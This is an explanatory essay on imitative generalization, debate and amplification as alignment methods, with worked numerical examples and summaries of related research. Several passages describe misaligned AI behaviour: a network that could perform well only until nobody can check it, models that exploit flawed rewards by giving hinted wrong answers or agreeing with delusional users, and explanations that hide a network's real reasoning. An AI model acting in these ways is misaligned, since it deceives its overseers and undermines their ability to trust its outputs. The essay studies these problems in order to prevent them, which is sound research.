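Even a perfect attribution tool would explain only why Alice's model tends to use energy arguments. If the model was trained on textbooks that favored those arguments, the tool could correctly trace the tendency to the books, whether or not energy was the better method. To decide whether it was, the judge needs to see problems where energy arguments failed as well as problems where they worked, including failures that had no influence on the model. Search tools could help by collecting relevant problems for Alice and Bob to sample. Alice and Bob would have to agree on the search terms first, because a search for "conservation of energy" would mostly find problems that somebody had already chosen to solve that way.

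## How could the lessons of a dataset be learned in a form people can read?

Imitative generalization searches for a readable model, called *z*. Christiano proposed the method under the name "learning the prior", and Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. The method also addresses the wider problem that a neural network can fit every example it sees and still learn the wrong lesson.

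### The network's prior

Developers normally train a network on a labelled dataset, *D*, and then use it on new questions, *D′*. Many rules can fit *D* equally well but give different answers on *D′*. Suppose *D* contains photographs of dogs labelled by breed, and every husky is standing on snow. The rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits these photos, but so does "if the lower half of the picture is mostly white, it shows a husky". If some of the huskies in *D′* are on grass, only the first rule will identify them. More photos like those in *D* would not help, because the huskies in them would be on snow too.

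A learner's prior is how strongly it favours each hypothesis before it sees any data. A network's prior follows implicitly from its architecture and training method, which may favour rules with small parameters, or whichever rule training reaches first. Training could easily reach a rule about white pixels before one about wolves. People who have never heard of huskies would still find the white-pixel rule absurd, because they know that a dog's breed doesn't depend on the ground under it. Barnes told Filan that there is no particular reason to believe the prior built into networks is good.

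The same problem affects questions that people cannot check. Developers can train a network only on questions with known answers. On those questions, "give the correct answer" and "give the answer a person would give" look almost the same. They differ where people would be wrong, which is where an AI system's knowledge would be most useful.

Mistakes in the labels make this worse. Suppose 10 labels out of 1,000 are wrong in a predictable way. A network's fit can be measured by its log-likelihood, the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the labels. A network that always gives 99% to the correct answer, and 1% to each of the ten wrong labels, scores about −56. A network that predicts what the labellers wrote, mistakes included, can give 99% to all 1,000 labels and score about −10. The labels are then about 10<sup>20</sup> times more likely under the second network.

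Barnes worried most about a network that reasons about its own training and how to get a high score, since nobody knows what it would do after training. In theory, training could favour such a network. If the built-in prior describes the world poorly, a system that works out better assumptions for itself will predict better than one that relies on the prior directly. But that system might predict well only to serve some other goal, and it could stop once nobody was able to check its answers. It is unclear how serious this is for real networks. The husky problem is much more ordinary and can arise without any such reasoning.

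### Searching for a guidebook

If *D* were small, a person could read it, learn its lessons and answer the questions in *D′* without a network. If *D′* were too large for people to answer in full, they could answer a random sample, and a network could learn to imitate them on the rest. In both cases, people would decide how the lessons of *D* apply to *D′*.

Real training sets are far too large to read, so imitative generalization gives people *z* to read instead. In Barnes's example, *z* is a guidebook to dog breeds. The people labelling the photos know roughly what dogs are but cannot tell the breeds apart, and no guidebook exists yet. The method finds one as follows:

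1. People look at possible guidebooks and judge how plausible each one is, before they know how well it fits the photos. A model learns to predict these judgments, which gives log *P*(*z*).
2. People take a guidebook as true, look at a photo *x* from *D*, and judge how likely it is to show breed *y*. A second model learns to predict these judgments, which gives log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*).
3. A search looks for the guidebook with the highest value of

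   log *P*(*z*) + Σ<sub>(*x*, *y*) ∈ *D*</sub> log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*).

4. As the search reaches new kinds of guidebook, people judge some of those too, and the developers retrain both models.
5. People use the best guidebook to label a random sample of photos from *D′*.
6. A final model learns to imitate those labels, and labels the rest of *D′*.

The first two models greatly reduce human work. Comparing 10,000 guidebooks on 100,000 photos takes a billion judgments, but people make only enough of them to train the models. The sum in step 3 also lets people judge one photo at a time, because once a labeller accepts a guidebook, the breed of one dog has no bearing on the breed of the next.

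People are bad at putting numbers on how plausible a guidebook is, so Barnes suggests asking them which of two guidebooks, or two labels, is more likely. A model can learn scores from many such comparisons. Adding the same amount to every guidebook's score would not change the winner, but the size of the differences matters. If the comparisons showed only that people always preferred one guidebook, the search could not determine how much evidence should outweigh that preference.

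People could also help the search by demonstrating how to edit a guidebook to make it more plausible or improve its fit, and another model could learn to make similar edits. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that nobody yet had a version of the method that seemed likely to work. The main difficulty was finding a form for *z* that people can understand and that is about as easy to optimize as an ordinary network.

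### Huskies in numbers

Suppose both rules about huskies have a log-likelihood of −10. This is roughly the score if *D* contains 95 huskies and people using either rule give each one a 90% chance of being a husky. People find the description of a wolf-like dog fairly plausible, with a log prior of −5, and the rule about white pixels very implausible, with a log prior of −20. A third guidebook lists the breed in each of the 95 photos.

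| What the guidebook tells people | Log prior | Log-likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| A white lower half means a husky | −20 | −10 | −30 |
| The breed in each of the 95 photos | −437 | 0 | −437 |

The wolf-like description scores 15 higher than the white-pixel rule, which corresponds to odds of about three million to one. The whole difference comes from the prior, since the two rules fit the data equally well. The list fits the data perfectly but wouldn't help with *D′*. If there are 100 breeds and people have no idea which one each photo shows, any particular list has a 1 in 100<sup>95</sup> chance of being right, so the list scores badly.

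People then use the winning guidebook to label *D′*. They label a photo of a wolf-like dog on grass as a husky, and the final model learns from photos of huskies on grass.

The data can still outweigh people's assumptions, which decide the result only where the data leave it open. Suppose the labels in *D* came from someone who called every dog on snow a husky, and *D* includes four dachshunds on snow with that label. If people using the white-pixel rule give each of these labels a 90% chance, and people using the wolf-like description give each a 1% chance, the four photos favour the white-pixel rule by 18 in log-likelihood, enough to outweigh its lower prior.

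This partly answers the objection that people are bad at judging what is plausible, which is why we need science. Scientists mostly improve on guesswork by collecting data, but they still have to choose among the countless theories that fit it. If people thought a network's prior was better than their own in some field, they could also rely on that. But if *D* leaves a question open and people's assumptions about it are wrong, they will carry the mistake over to *D′*. The risk seems small when the subject is dogs and larger for subjects such as protein folding, where most people have no sense of what is plausible.

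Barnes mentioned another guidebook that would fit extremely well: "copy the output of this big neural net". If its log-likelihood is −1, it beats the wolf-like description unless its log prior is below −14. People have good reason to set the prior that low, because they can't tell what the network will do on *D′*. Barnes hoped that if the network contains any structure people could understand, a guidebook explaining that structure would score higher than an instruction to trust the network.

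### Who does the generalizing?

An ordinary network trains on *D* and is then used on *D′*, which may be very different. In imitative generalization, each model works only on the kind of input it trained on. The model of *P*(*z*) rates guidebooks like those that people have rated. The model of *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) takes photos from *D* and candidate guidebooks from the search. The final model trains on a random sample of *D′* and labels the rest of *D′*. People make the step from *D* to *D′* by reading the guidebook and applying it to new photos.

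People have to keep judging new guidebooks during the search because searching for the highest score also favors guidebooks that the models overrate. If people judged only the first few hundred, the search might end at a text unlike any of them, whose high score would reflect the network's prior.

The final model still has a network's prior, so two networks with different architectures would disagree about some photos even after training on the same labels. This matters much less when the training photos are a random sample of the ones the model will label. People can also check the model at any time by using the guidebook to label more photos. If they check 1,000 at random and find no mistakes, the error rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Rarer failures need other safeguards.

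The check shows only that the model agrees with people who use the guidebook. If the guidebook is wrong about huskies, the people and the model will make the same mistakes. The check also covers only the photos available now. If new kinds of photo arrive next year, people will have to label some of them and retrain the final model. All of this assumes the models are good enough to imitate people closely. With weaker models, the result depends partly on people and partly on the network.

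### One hypothesis or many?

The search follows Bayes' rule for revising beliefs after seeing data. The probability of a hypothesis after seeing *D*, called its posterior, is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability of *D* under that hypothesis. Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum in step 3. If each *z* is a single hypothesis, such as one definite rule for every breed, the search finds the *z* with the highest posterior.

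A single best hypothesis can make people too confident. Suppose people think a breed is equally likely to be recognisable by its pointy ears or by its curled tail. The data have a probability of 0.6 if it is the ears and 0.2 if it is the tail, so the posterior is 75% for the ears and 25% for the tail. People then see a photo of a dog with pointy ears and a straight tail. Those whose guidebook mentions only the ears will be sure that the dog belongs to the breed, when they should be only 75% sure.

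Barnes told Filan that *z* is not meant to be a single best guess, but the best distribution over hypotheses. A guidebook can express a distribution in words, by saying that the ears are probably what matters but that it could be the tail. Finding the right distribution requires a different formula. Let *q* be a distribution over hypotheses *h*, and let *p* be people's prior. The posterior is the *q* that maximizes

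E<sub>*q*</sub>[log *P*(*D* | *h*)] − KL(*q* ‖ *p*).

The first term is the average log-likelihood of the hypotheses, weighted by *q*. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *q*(*h*) log(*q*(*h*)/*p*(*h*)), which is zero when *q* equals the prior and grows as *q* moves away from it. The expression equals log *P*(*D*) − KL(*q* ‖ posterior). Since log *P*(*D*) doesn't depend on *q* and a divergence is never negative, the expression is largest when *q* is the posterior.

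| Probability given to the ears | Average log-likelihood | Divergence from the prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.06 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 75% | −0.79 | 0.13 | −0.92 |
| 100% | −0.51 | 0.69 | −1.20 |

The appendix of *Imitative Generalisation* has a plus sign in front of the divergence where there should be a minus. With a plus, the search would favour moving away from people's prior, and in this example it would settle on 100%.

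The search also has to take the logarithms of people's probabilities before averaging them, so people need to judge each photo under each hypothesis separately. If they gave one blended probability per photo, the search would generally not find the posterior. For example, if half the photos fitted only the hypothesis about ears and half only the one about the tail, blended judgments would favour a guidebook that gave each hypothesis 50%, as if the breed changed from photo to photo.

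Researchers have tried weighing several written hypotheses on small problems. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) used a game in which people see a few numbers and judge which others belong to the same hidden concept. A language model suggested up to 100 descriptions in English, such as "powers of two", and a program weighted each one by its prior probability and its fit to the numbers. Narrower concepts that contain all the numbers fit better, so after 16, 8, 2 and 64, the six powers of two from 2 to 64 fit about 4,800 times better than the fifty even numbers up to 100. The program then combined the descriptions' predictions using these weights.

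Ellis's program learned the prior by adjusting it until the combined predictions matched people's judgments about which numbers belonged, so nobody had to rate a description. The same approach might work for learning *P*(*z*) when people find guidebooks hard to rate. In a second test, with 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes, the method explained 81% of the variation in people's answers, and Ellis found that fitting the prior to people was critical. But each of these concepts fits into a sentence or so, and people can look at all the examples themselves, so the results are only weak evidence about datasets that nobody can read.

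A program that keeps only a few hypotheses can also be misled by the order of the data. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise a set of weighted hypotheses as each new example arrived. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30", and keep to it after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. If 31 comes near the end, they choose multiples of three and ignore the 31. The program made the same error, and with 20 hypotheses instead of 70 it reproduced the stronger effect found in distracted people. This was a success for Piriyakulkij and colleagues, who wanted to model human thinking, but it would be a defect in a search for *z*, because the order of the photos should make no difference.

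### Why not just ask for an explanation?

A simpler plan, training one network to label the photos and explain its answers, would not ensure that the explanations matched how the network reached those answers. Developers would reward correct labels and penalize explanations that sounded suspicious, but the network could detect huskies by the snow and write "large, fluffy and wolf-like" every time. It would get full marks for its labels and explanations on *D* but miss the huskies on grass in *D′*, and developers could not have predicted this from its explanations.

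In imitative generalization, *z* affects the labels only through the people who read it. If the guidebook leaves out how to recognise a husky, people will label huskies badly and the guidebook will score badly. A rule about snow could help them label *D*, but it would have to be in the guidebook, where they would see it and mark it down.

Biddulph and Carroll tested a similar idea with language models in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026). They improved a model's system prompt, the written instructions it receives before each task, instead of changing its parameters. A second, more capable model read the first model's answers and rewards, then rewrote the instructions. The prompt played the role of *z*, and the first model that of the people who read it. A reader of Biddulph's post about the work, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), pointed out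 the similarity to imitative generalization and knew of no experiments on that method itself.

The researchers deliberately used flawed rewards. In one task, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, and the model earned the reward on those questions only by giving that answer. In another, users asked whether a delusional idea was true, and the model earned the reward by agreeing with users who trusted AI uncritically and giving sensible answers to everyone else.

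Prompts that often made the model exploit these flaws usually described the trick in plain English. Models that had learned the same tricks through ordinary reinforcement learning mentioned them less consistently in their written reasoning. In most of the experiments, though, the rewriting model was told to look for such tricks. Another language model then edited the prompts after being told which trick to remove. With the edited prompts, the model that had exploited the flaws cheated less and did better at the intended task.

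This search used no human prior. The rewriting model optimized only for reward, so "give the hinted answer" could win, just as the white-pixel rule might without people's judgment. Editing the prompt afterwards corrected this, but only because the editor knew what to remove. With a prior, an implausible instruction would count against the prompt during the search, which would push the search toward a better one.

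The experiments also showed two ways readable instructions can hide a lesson. In rare cases, a prompt led the model to cheat indirectly, and some of the effect remained after the editor had deleted the main description. Prompts could also leave out anything the model already did. In an early version of a third task, the model was supposed to criticise its own answers but rarely did so whatever the prompt said, so it needed no instruction to hide its mistakes. Similarly, a guidebook for people could leave out the rule that dogs on snow are huskies if the labellers already assumed it, because the search would gain little by including it.

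In two of the three tasks, no prompt achieved as much reward as reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model. Biddulph and Carroll point out that a single prompt can hold only a limited amount of information. A guidebook short enough to read would have the same limit, so developers might prefer the network that had learned more.

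## How would debaters use the learned model to settle a dispute?

The guidebook to dog breeds was short enough to read before labelling photos, but a *z* containing everything a large network could learn from its data would be much too long. *Learning the prior* (paulfchristiano, 2020) starts with a few pages of background material and then considers replacing them with a library of facts and rules of thumb. No judge could read the whole library, so two debaters would search it and quote the few lines that matter for the question.

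*Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to having a few hours with Wikipedia before answering each question. People would give better answers than they could from memory, but they would still decide for themselves what follows from what they read. Barnes told Filan that debates using such a *z* could end either in a step of reasoning or in "stuff we learned from data".

### Debates during the search

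Debaters are already needed during the search for *z*. The search scores each candidate by how plausible people find it and how well people who accept it can predict the examples in *D*. If the candidate is a library, people need help with both judgments. For plausibility, one debater might point to an unreasonable entry and argue that it should lower the whole library's score, while the other defends the entry. For prediction, the debaters take an example from *D* and argue about what someone who believed everything in *z* would predict, quoting the relevant entries.

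The judge rewards the debaters for showing what *z* implies about the example, not for predicting it correctly. The search then compares the implied prediction with the label. Charlie Steiner, a reader of *Learning the prior*, worried that the network applying *z* might itself store facts about the data, where people could not inspect them. Christiano replied that storing such facts would not help the network in training, because developers train it only to match human judgments. A fact that helps to predict *D* therefore has to go into *z*.

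With a billion examples and thousands of candidates, nobody could hold a debate for every score. As in ordinary debate, a model that imitates the judge can give most verdicts, and trained debaters can usually answer without debating.

### Energy or forces, with *z*

Suppose *D* consists of solved problems, each labelled by whether the answer was right, and developers have already learned *z* from *D*. Without *z*, neither Alice nor Bob could show whether reasoning with energy or with forces more often leads people to the right answer in mechanics.

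A student now wants to calculate the speed of a sled at the bottom of a curved, icy slope, and asks which method to use. Alice recommends energy. She quotes an entry in *z* about problems that ask for a speed and have negligible friction. It gives a success rate of about 80% for solvers who use energy and 60% for those who use forces. She adds that the sled problem is one of these.

If Bob denies that *z* contains the entry, the judge looks it up, which settles the matter as long as neither debater can alter *z*. If Alice left out an important exception in the next sentence, Bob can quote the exception. Neither debater has to remember the totals behind the 80%, as they would if they were halving the dataset.

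Bob might instead accept the entry but deny that it supports Alice's answer. He says there is gravel on the slope, so friction is not negligible. Alice replies that the gravel begins past the point where the student wants to know the speed. The judge reads the problem and sees that she is right, so reasoning settles this objection. If the sled had crossed the gravel first, Bob could have quoted another entry, about problems with friction, and that lesson from the data would have settled the dispute.

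They might also disagree about whether ice counts as "negligible" friction. Bob cannot cross-examine Alice about the word, because she did not write the entry. But judges had to interpret the word many times when scoring *z* on *D*. If they counted ice as negligible friction, the entry's figures describe icy slopes, and the debaters should read the word the same way.

Finally, Bob might say that the entry is false, because in his experience forces work better. The judge has to reject this objection, because the debate is about what to conclude if everything in *z* is true, and reopening an entry would mean going back to the data. Bob's objection belonged in the search, where a rival *z* with the two figures swapped could have competed with this one.

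Suppose solvers in *D* used energy on 100 of these problems and got 80 right, and used forces on another 100 and got 60 right. The log-likelihood of these results is

80 ln 0.8 + 20 ln 0.2 + 60 ln 0.6 + 40 ln 0.4 ≈ −117.3

under Alice's entry. Under the swapped entry it is

80 ln 0.6 + 20 ln 0.4 + 60 ln 0.8 + 40 ln 0.2 ≈ −137.0.

The difference of 19.6 corresponds to odds of more than 300 million to one. The swapped entry could have won only if people had found Alice's entry extraordinarily implausible. This settles that objection, and the other two have been answered, so Alice wins the debate.

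An entry that was not needed for any example in *D* could escape this test and still decide a debate about *D′*. Christiano expects the debates about plausibility to catch such entries, because a debater attacking *z* would gain by pointing out that an entry complicates *z* without helping to predict anything. Every part of *z* that matters later should therefore have come up, at least implicitly, during the search.

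### What this saves

To settle Alice and Bob's dispute, the judge reads one entry in *z* and a line of the student's problem. Without *z*, Alice and Bob would have to go back through the data, and do so again for the next similar claim.

Barnes describes learning *z* as a single pass over the data, but it would probably take many more, since the search has to score many candidates. Going through *D* 10,000 times would take about as much compute as settling 10,000 claims by rereading. Training a debater could easily involve more disputed claims than that, and settling each additional one with *z* would take very little compute.

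The saving depends on *z* being much smaller than *D*. A reader, jon_crescent, asked Christiano why people with enough help to use an enormous *z* could not use that help to consult *D* directly. Christiano expected *z* to be about the size of the network's parameters, which are already a compressed form of the data. jon_crescent agreed that, in that case, it is clearly better to compress the data once and reuse the result for all later questions. If *z* were as long as *D*, the advantage would be much less clear. Christiano added that people consulting *D* directly would still have to work out how to use it, and do so at least as well as an ordinary network.

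### Does *z* add safety or only capability?

Lukas Finnveden raised a related doubt in the comments on *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Developers could train debaters on the questions in *D′* without *z*, and let the debaters and the judge browse *D* as needed. Finnveden could see how adding *z* might make this approach much more competitive with ordinary training, but not how it would make the debaters more trustworthy.

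Barnes replied that the distinction isn't very clear, because developers can usually trade one kind of problem for the other. When a model knows something only from a large dataset, developers lose capability if they reread the data or distrust the answer, and they create a safety problem if they just hope the answer is right. Barnes saw *z* as a way for people to get trustworthy answers to more kinds of questions without an impractical amount of work.

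Finnveden also asked whether *z* let the method solve new problems or only made it more efficient, and was willing to count an exponential speedup as solving new problems. Barnes said it let the method solve new problems, given how much work rereading the dataset would take.

Finnveden's point seems right for developers with unlimited time, who could get equally trustworthy answers by rereading. Real developers could instead train a network on *D* and use its answers. If the safe method needs a billion steps per claim and the unsafe one needs a single run of the network, many will choose the unsafe one. Christiano similarly said in the exchange with jon_crescent that the method has to do as well as an unaligned system that has learned from *D*, not just better than unaided people.

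The knowledge in *z* may also improve safety by helping the judge recognise bad answers. In the comments on *Learning the prior*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a model that people train on *N* answers and then use for 10*N* more. If each answer has a 1/(10*N*) chance of being catastrophic, there is about a 90% chance that none appears in training and about a 63% chance that at least one appears in use. Christiano agreed that the method controls only the average quality of the answers, so such rare failures need a separate solution. Searching for them is useful only if people can recognise a bad answer, which they may be unable to do without the knowledge in *z*.

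This benefit would disappear if the debaters behaved unpredictably on new questions. A debater that learned to quote *z* only in debates about *D* might do something else on *D′*, and people would again be relying on how a network happens to generalize. When jon_crescent raised this problem, Christiano answered that developers should train the debaters on both sets of questions, or train separate debaters for each. They can do this without knowing the correct answers for *D′*, because the judge's verdict determines the reward.

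### One false entry

Suppose *z* contains the swapped figures. Bob quotes them against Alice. She is right about the sled, but she has no reply the judge is allowed to accept, so Bob wins this debate and every other one that depends on the entry. If such debates are one in a thousand, a million debates will produce a thousand wrong verdicts, all in the same direction. Training will reward both debaters for recommending forces, and eventually neither will defend energy.

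A false entry also weakens arguments that seem well supported. A stable argument with five sub-claims can still hold if one of them is wrong, but if all five depend on the same false entry, they can all be wrong together.

Such errors are most likely to survive where *D* has few relevant examples. If solvers had tried each method on only five problems of this kind and got four right with energy and three with forces, the data would favour the true entry by only about 2.7 to one. A slight human preference for the swapped figures would reverse the result. If problems of this kind were common in *D′*, the wrong entry might then decide many debates.

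Alice could still win by finding other entries in *z* that contradict the false one. Developers could also let the debaters test an entry on a random sample of the data, though this would rarely help where the data are sparse. If people discover the error, they can correct a single entry, but they also have to retrain the debaters that learned to rely on it.

Irving's view of debate and amplification shows why better debating would not remove the error. In this view, both are faster ways to evaluate a large computation. In principle, one could follow every branch of it instead of letting the debaters choose one. For debate to be safe, the full computation and slightly altered versions of it must be safe, and training must arrive at one of those versions. Irving warns that systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe, however well training goes. A false entry in *z* can do the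 same, since a judge who followed every branch would still be told to believe it.

### Debate or amplification in practice

People could also consult *z* through amplification. For the student's question, a person might ask one copy of a model what *z* contains about finding speeds, and another whether friction affects the sled. No copy would look for the gravel unless the person thought to ask about it.

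Barnes told Filan that debate was mainly a way to study the problem. Barnes mostly expected developers to use something more like amplification, and as far as Barnes knew, so did Christiano. Debate is easier to think about and much easier to test with people. Testing amplification on a tree of 30 questions might require 30 people, so that nobody sees the whole context, whereas a debate needs only two debaters and a judge. Barnes also thought the two methods had basically the same limitations, so a winning dishonest strategy in debate would suggest a problem in amplification. Barnes thought Irving was perhaps more inclined to expect developers to use something like debate.

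Irving had been more cautious in a 2018 forum discussion of a paper he co-wrote, saying it was "too early to really distinguish amplification vs. debate in practice". Debate can work with shorter arguments, because an opponent can pick out one branch among a great many, while a person using amplification may struggle to think of the subquestion that reveals a flaw. Amplification seems less adversarial, since the model can learn by imitation rather than by trying to win. Irving added that neither he nor Christiano wanted to rely heavily on that advantage.

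Another of the paper's authors, apparently Christiano, expected amplification to eventually need reinforcement learning as well as imitation. A model would offer two answers, and a person would choose the better one after asking the model subquestions. This is close to debate. He thought debate's main advantage was in how it chooses subquestions for training. Amplification might never reach an error deep in the tree of subquestions, but a debater who knew about the error could steer the debate towards it.

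Developers may be able to combine methods. Barnes suggested that they could hold a short debate and have a person assisted by amplification judge it. In the sled example, Bob would still have a reason to mention the gravel, and the judge could ask a copy of the model what *z* contains about friction.

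## What could the learned model be made of?

A guidebook to dog breeds can be a few pages of text, but a *z* that replaces a large neural network has to meet three conflicting demands. It must hold whatever a network could learn from *D*, or developers will prefer the network. It must be about as easy to optimize as a network, or the search will never find a good *z*. People must also be able to read it so that they can judge its plausibility and use it to label *D′*.

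### "Trust this black box"

A neural network meets the first two demands by itself, so the search might settle on a guidebook whose instruction is to copy a network's output. Barnes also described this guidebook to Filan as "just trust this big black box".

In the husky example, the wolf-like description scored −15. A black box with a log-likelihood of −2 would score higher unless its log prior were below −13, which is a prior probability of about one in 440,000. People might well be suspicious enough of a black box to give it a prior that low.

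But the difference in fit grows with the amount of data, while the priors stay the same. With 100 times as many photos and the same quality of fit, the log-likelihoods would be −1,000 for the description and −200 for the network. The black box would then score higher unless its log prior was below −805, or about one in 10<sup>350</sup>. Nobody could justify being that sure that a network is untrustworthy. On large datasets, the human prior can therefore rule out the black box only if some readable *z* fits the data nearly as well.

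### Writing it all down

A long text would be the most familiar kind of *z*. Debaters can find the relevant lines for the judge, so length alone doesn't rule it out, but the text could be enormous. Morris and colleagues estimate that a network can store 3.6 bits per parameter, which comes to about 25 billion bits for a network with 7 billion parameters. Even if each character of text carried eight bits, far more than English does, those bits would fill over 3,000 books of a million characters each.

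Searching for such a text is hard too. When developers train a network, they calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the fit changes with each parameter, and use it to adjust billions of parameters at once. A text has no gradient, because there is nothing halfway between the words "fluffy" and "short-haired". The search has to try a whole edit and check whether the new text scores better.

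Barnes thinks the biggest problem is that some knowledge may not fit into words at any reasonable length. People recognise dogs partly by patterns they can't describe, and a few photos probably teach a breed better than a page of text. Adding diagrams to *z* might be enough for dogs, since human vision is well suited to the task. It is much less clear what would help people follow instructions about how proteins fold. Barnes told Filan that writing out everything AlphaFold knows as text would be extremely inefficient, and that people reading it would have no idea what was going on.

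### A text that nobody has written

Christiano thought that a text expressing complex beliefs might be many orders of magnitude larger than the network that uses it. In the original proposal, another model, *M*, would therefore take a number *i* and return the *i*th word of a text trillions of words long.

Christiano doubted that this would work for ordinary text, since it could make *M*'s task too hard. To supply word 600 billion, for example, *M* would have to know what the surrounding sentence was about, even though nobody had written it. He preferred a hierarchy in which each description unpacks into slightly simpler ones, until they are simple enough for a person to read. A guide to dogs might unpack into groups of breeds, then single breeds, then the coat, ears and tail of a husky. If each description had ten parts, twelve levels would hold a trillion short passages, and a reader could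 reach any of them in twelve steps. *M* would only have to unpack one description at a time.

Under this plan, the search would adjust a compact code rather than edit sentences. The code would be a list of numbers that developers could optimize much as they optimize a network, and *M* would unpack it into the whole hierarchy. They would train *M* to imitate the hypotheses that people would propose with the help of amplification, so that people could follow the unpacked hierarchy. Christiano called this an open problem in machine learning but saw no reason it should be impossible.

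About a year later, Christiano had mostly moved away from the idea. In the exchange with jon_crescent, he wrote that *z* would have to reflect the structure of the network that learned from *D*, instead of coming from a second model that outputs everything the network knows. Obfuscated arguments seem to have been part of the reason. People could use an enormous *z* only through debate or amplification, and a debater might know what *z* implied without being able to find the passages that showed it.

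Christiano turned to a simpler case, in which *z* is about as large as the network and people have plenty of time to examine it. Even this seemed very hard, and perhaps only restated the original problem. In 2022 Irving also thought it likely that *z* would be the network's weights. A list of weights alone is as opaque as the network itself, so people would need some account of what the weights do.

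### A network with annotations

Barnes suggests a *z* that combines a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. For example, one note might read "neuron 327 indicates dog ears" and another "the last neuron indicates a husky". The search adjusts the weights and notes together to find a combination that people consider plausible and that helps them predict *D* when they trust the notes and can run the network. Developers could start from a network already trained on *D*, which would contain useful detectors for parts of dogs.

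The notes don't have to explain everything. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photos. With only a text to follow, this person would have to calculate where the edges were in each image, pixel by pixel. An annotated network would let them check whether the detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats had responded, and reason from there.

Some notes may be false. For example, the notes might describe two parts of the network as detectors for pointy and floppy ears when those parts detect boats and aeroplanes. People who rely on these notes will label the dogs in *D* badly, so the log-likelihood will fall.

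A snow detector with the note "husky detector" is more dangerous. All the huskies in *D* are on snow, so people who trust the note will still label them correctly. The human prior is supposed to catch this error. People can see how the parts of the network connect, and will notice that the "husky detector" responds only to snow, not to ears, tail or coat. They know that snow doesn't determine a dog's breed, so they give this *z* a low prior.

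Here is how the candidates might compare, using invented priors for the three networks:

| What *z* contains | Log prior | Log-likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of a wolf-like dog | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| A network without notes | −16 | −2 | −18 |
| A network whose husky detector uses ears, tail and coat | −8 | −2 | −10 |
| A network whose husky detector uses only snow | −22 | −2 | −24 |

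The network that uses ears, tail and coat wins because it fits as well as the black box and people can see why it works. The snow network loses, but it would gain 6 points if the search deleted its notes, making it a black box. If people are too lenient towards unexplained networks, the search can raise the score of a bad *z* by deleting the notes that show how it works.

The search could also find a more misleading note, such as "thick white coat" for the snow detector, which would make its connection to the husky detector look reasonable. People would then have to examine that detector's inputs, and perhaps continue down to edges and colours. Barnes did not know what kind of notes would let people understand a network well enough to judge its plausibility or use all its knowledge.

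### Olah's microscope

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks. Chris Olah, who led a team working on it at OpenAI, hoped that people could learn from a network without acting on its output. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) explains that developers would train a network to predict data, look inside it to find out what it had learned, and use those lessons themselves. Google Translate, for example, gives people translations, but the same network used as a microscope would show them the linguistic knowledge it uses to translate.

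Olah imagined converting a network into code that people could understand, even if it was as long as the Linux kernel. His colleague Gabriel Goh explained in the comments that the readable version should be able to replace the original network without reducing its accuracy. Much other interpretability research aims only to approximate what a network does in particular cases.

Imitative generalization aims to produce a similar readable object. Olah would train the network and then extract its knowledge, while Barnes and Christiano would search directly among things people can read. A direct search can replace an unreadable network with a more readable one that fits equally well. It also tests each interpretation by checking whether people who believe it can predict *D*. But if nobody can put a network's knowledge into a readable form, neither plan will work.

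Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI systems that act for themselves. He also expected the most capable networks to develop concepts that were precise but increasingly alien, and so harder and harder for people to learn. Studying vision networks had taught him a lot about telling dogs apart. But in a review of evhub's post about a year later, Filan knew of no new go knowledge that had come from looking inside go programs, although players had learned from the moves the programs chose.

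### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers have had more success with chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's activations, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't already have.

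They represented each concept as a direction in the space of activations. To find one, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a simple direction along which the preferred line scored higher at every step. This method could miss any concept that the network represents in a more complicated way.

Fewer than one in 50 of the directions that Schut and colleagues found passed both of their tests. They first tested whether each direction was teachable by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then trying that version on new positions of the same kind. This eliminated 97.6% of the directions. They also dropped 27.1% of the rest because these fit AlphaZero's games no better than they fit human games.

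Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The group found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. One grandmaster went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

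Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. With only four players, differences in puzzle difficulty could have affected the results. The players might also have learned to look for unnatural moves in general, although experts at this level do that anyway.

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without written descriptions. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that makes a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind this puzzle and a second one, but warned that their explanation might not capture it fully.

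This is some evidence that people can absorb a network's knowledge without putting it into words, as Barnes suggested they might with pictures of dogs. Such knowledge would still be difficult to use in a debate, because a debater can't quote a concept that nobody has written down. The debater could show the judge similar positions, but that would help only if the judge could learn from them as a grandmaster does.

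### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains models to describe activations in words. One model reads an activation from a language model and writes a description of it. A second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. AI agents that used these descriptions were better than others at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and could succeed even without seeing its training data.

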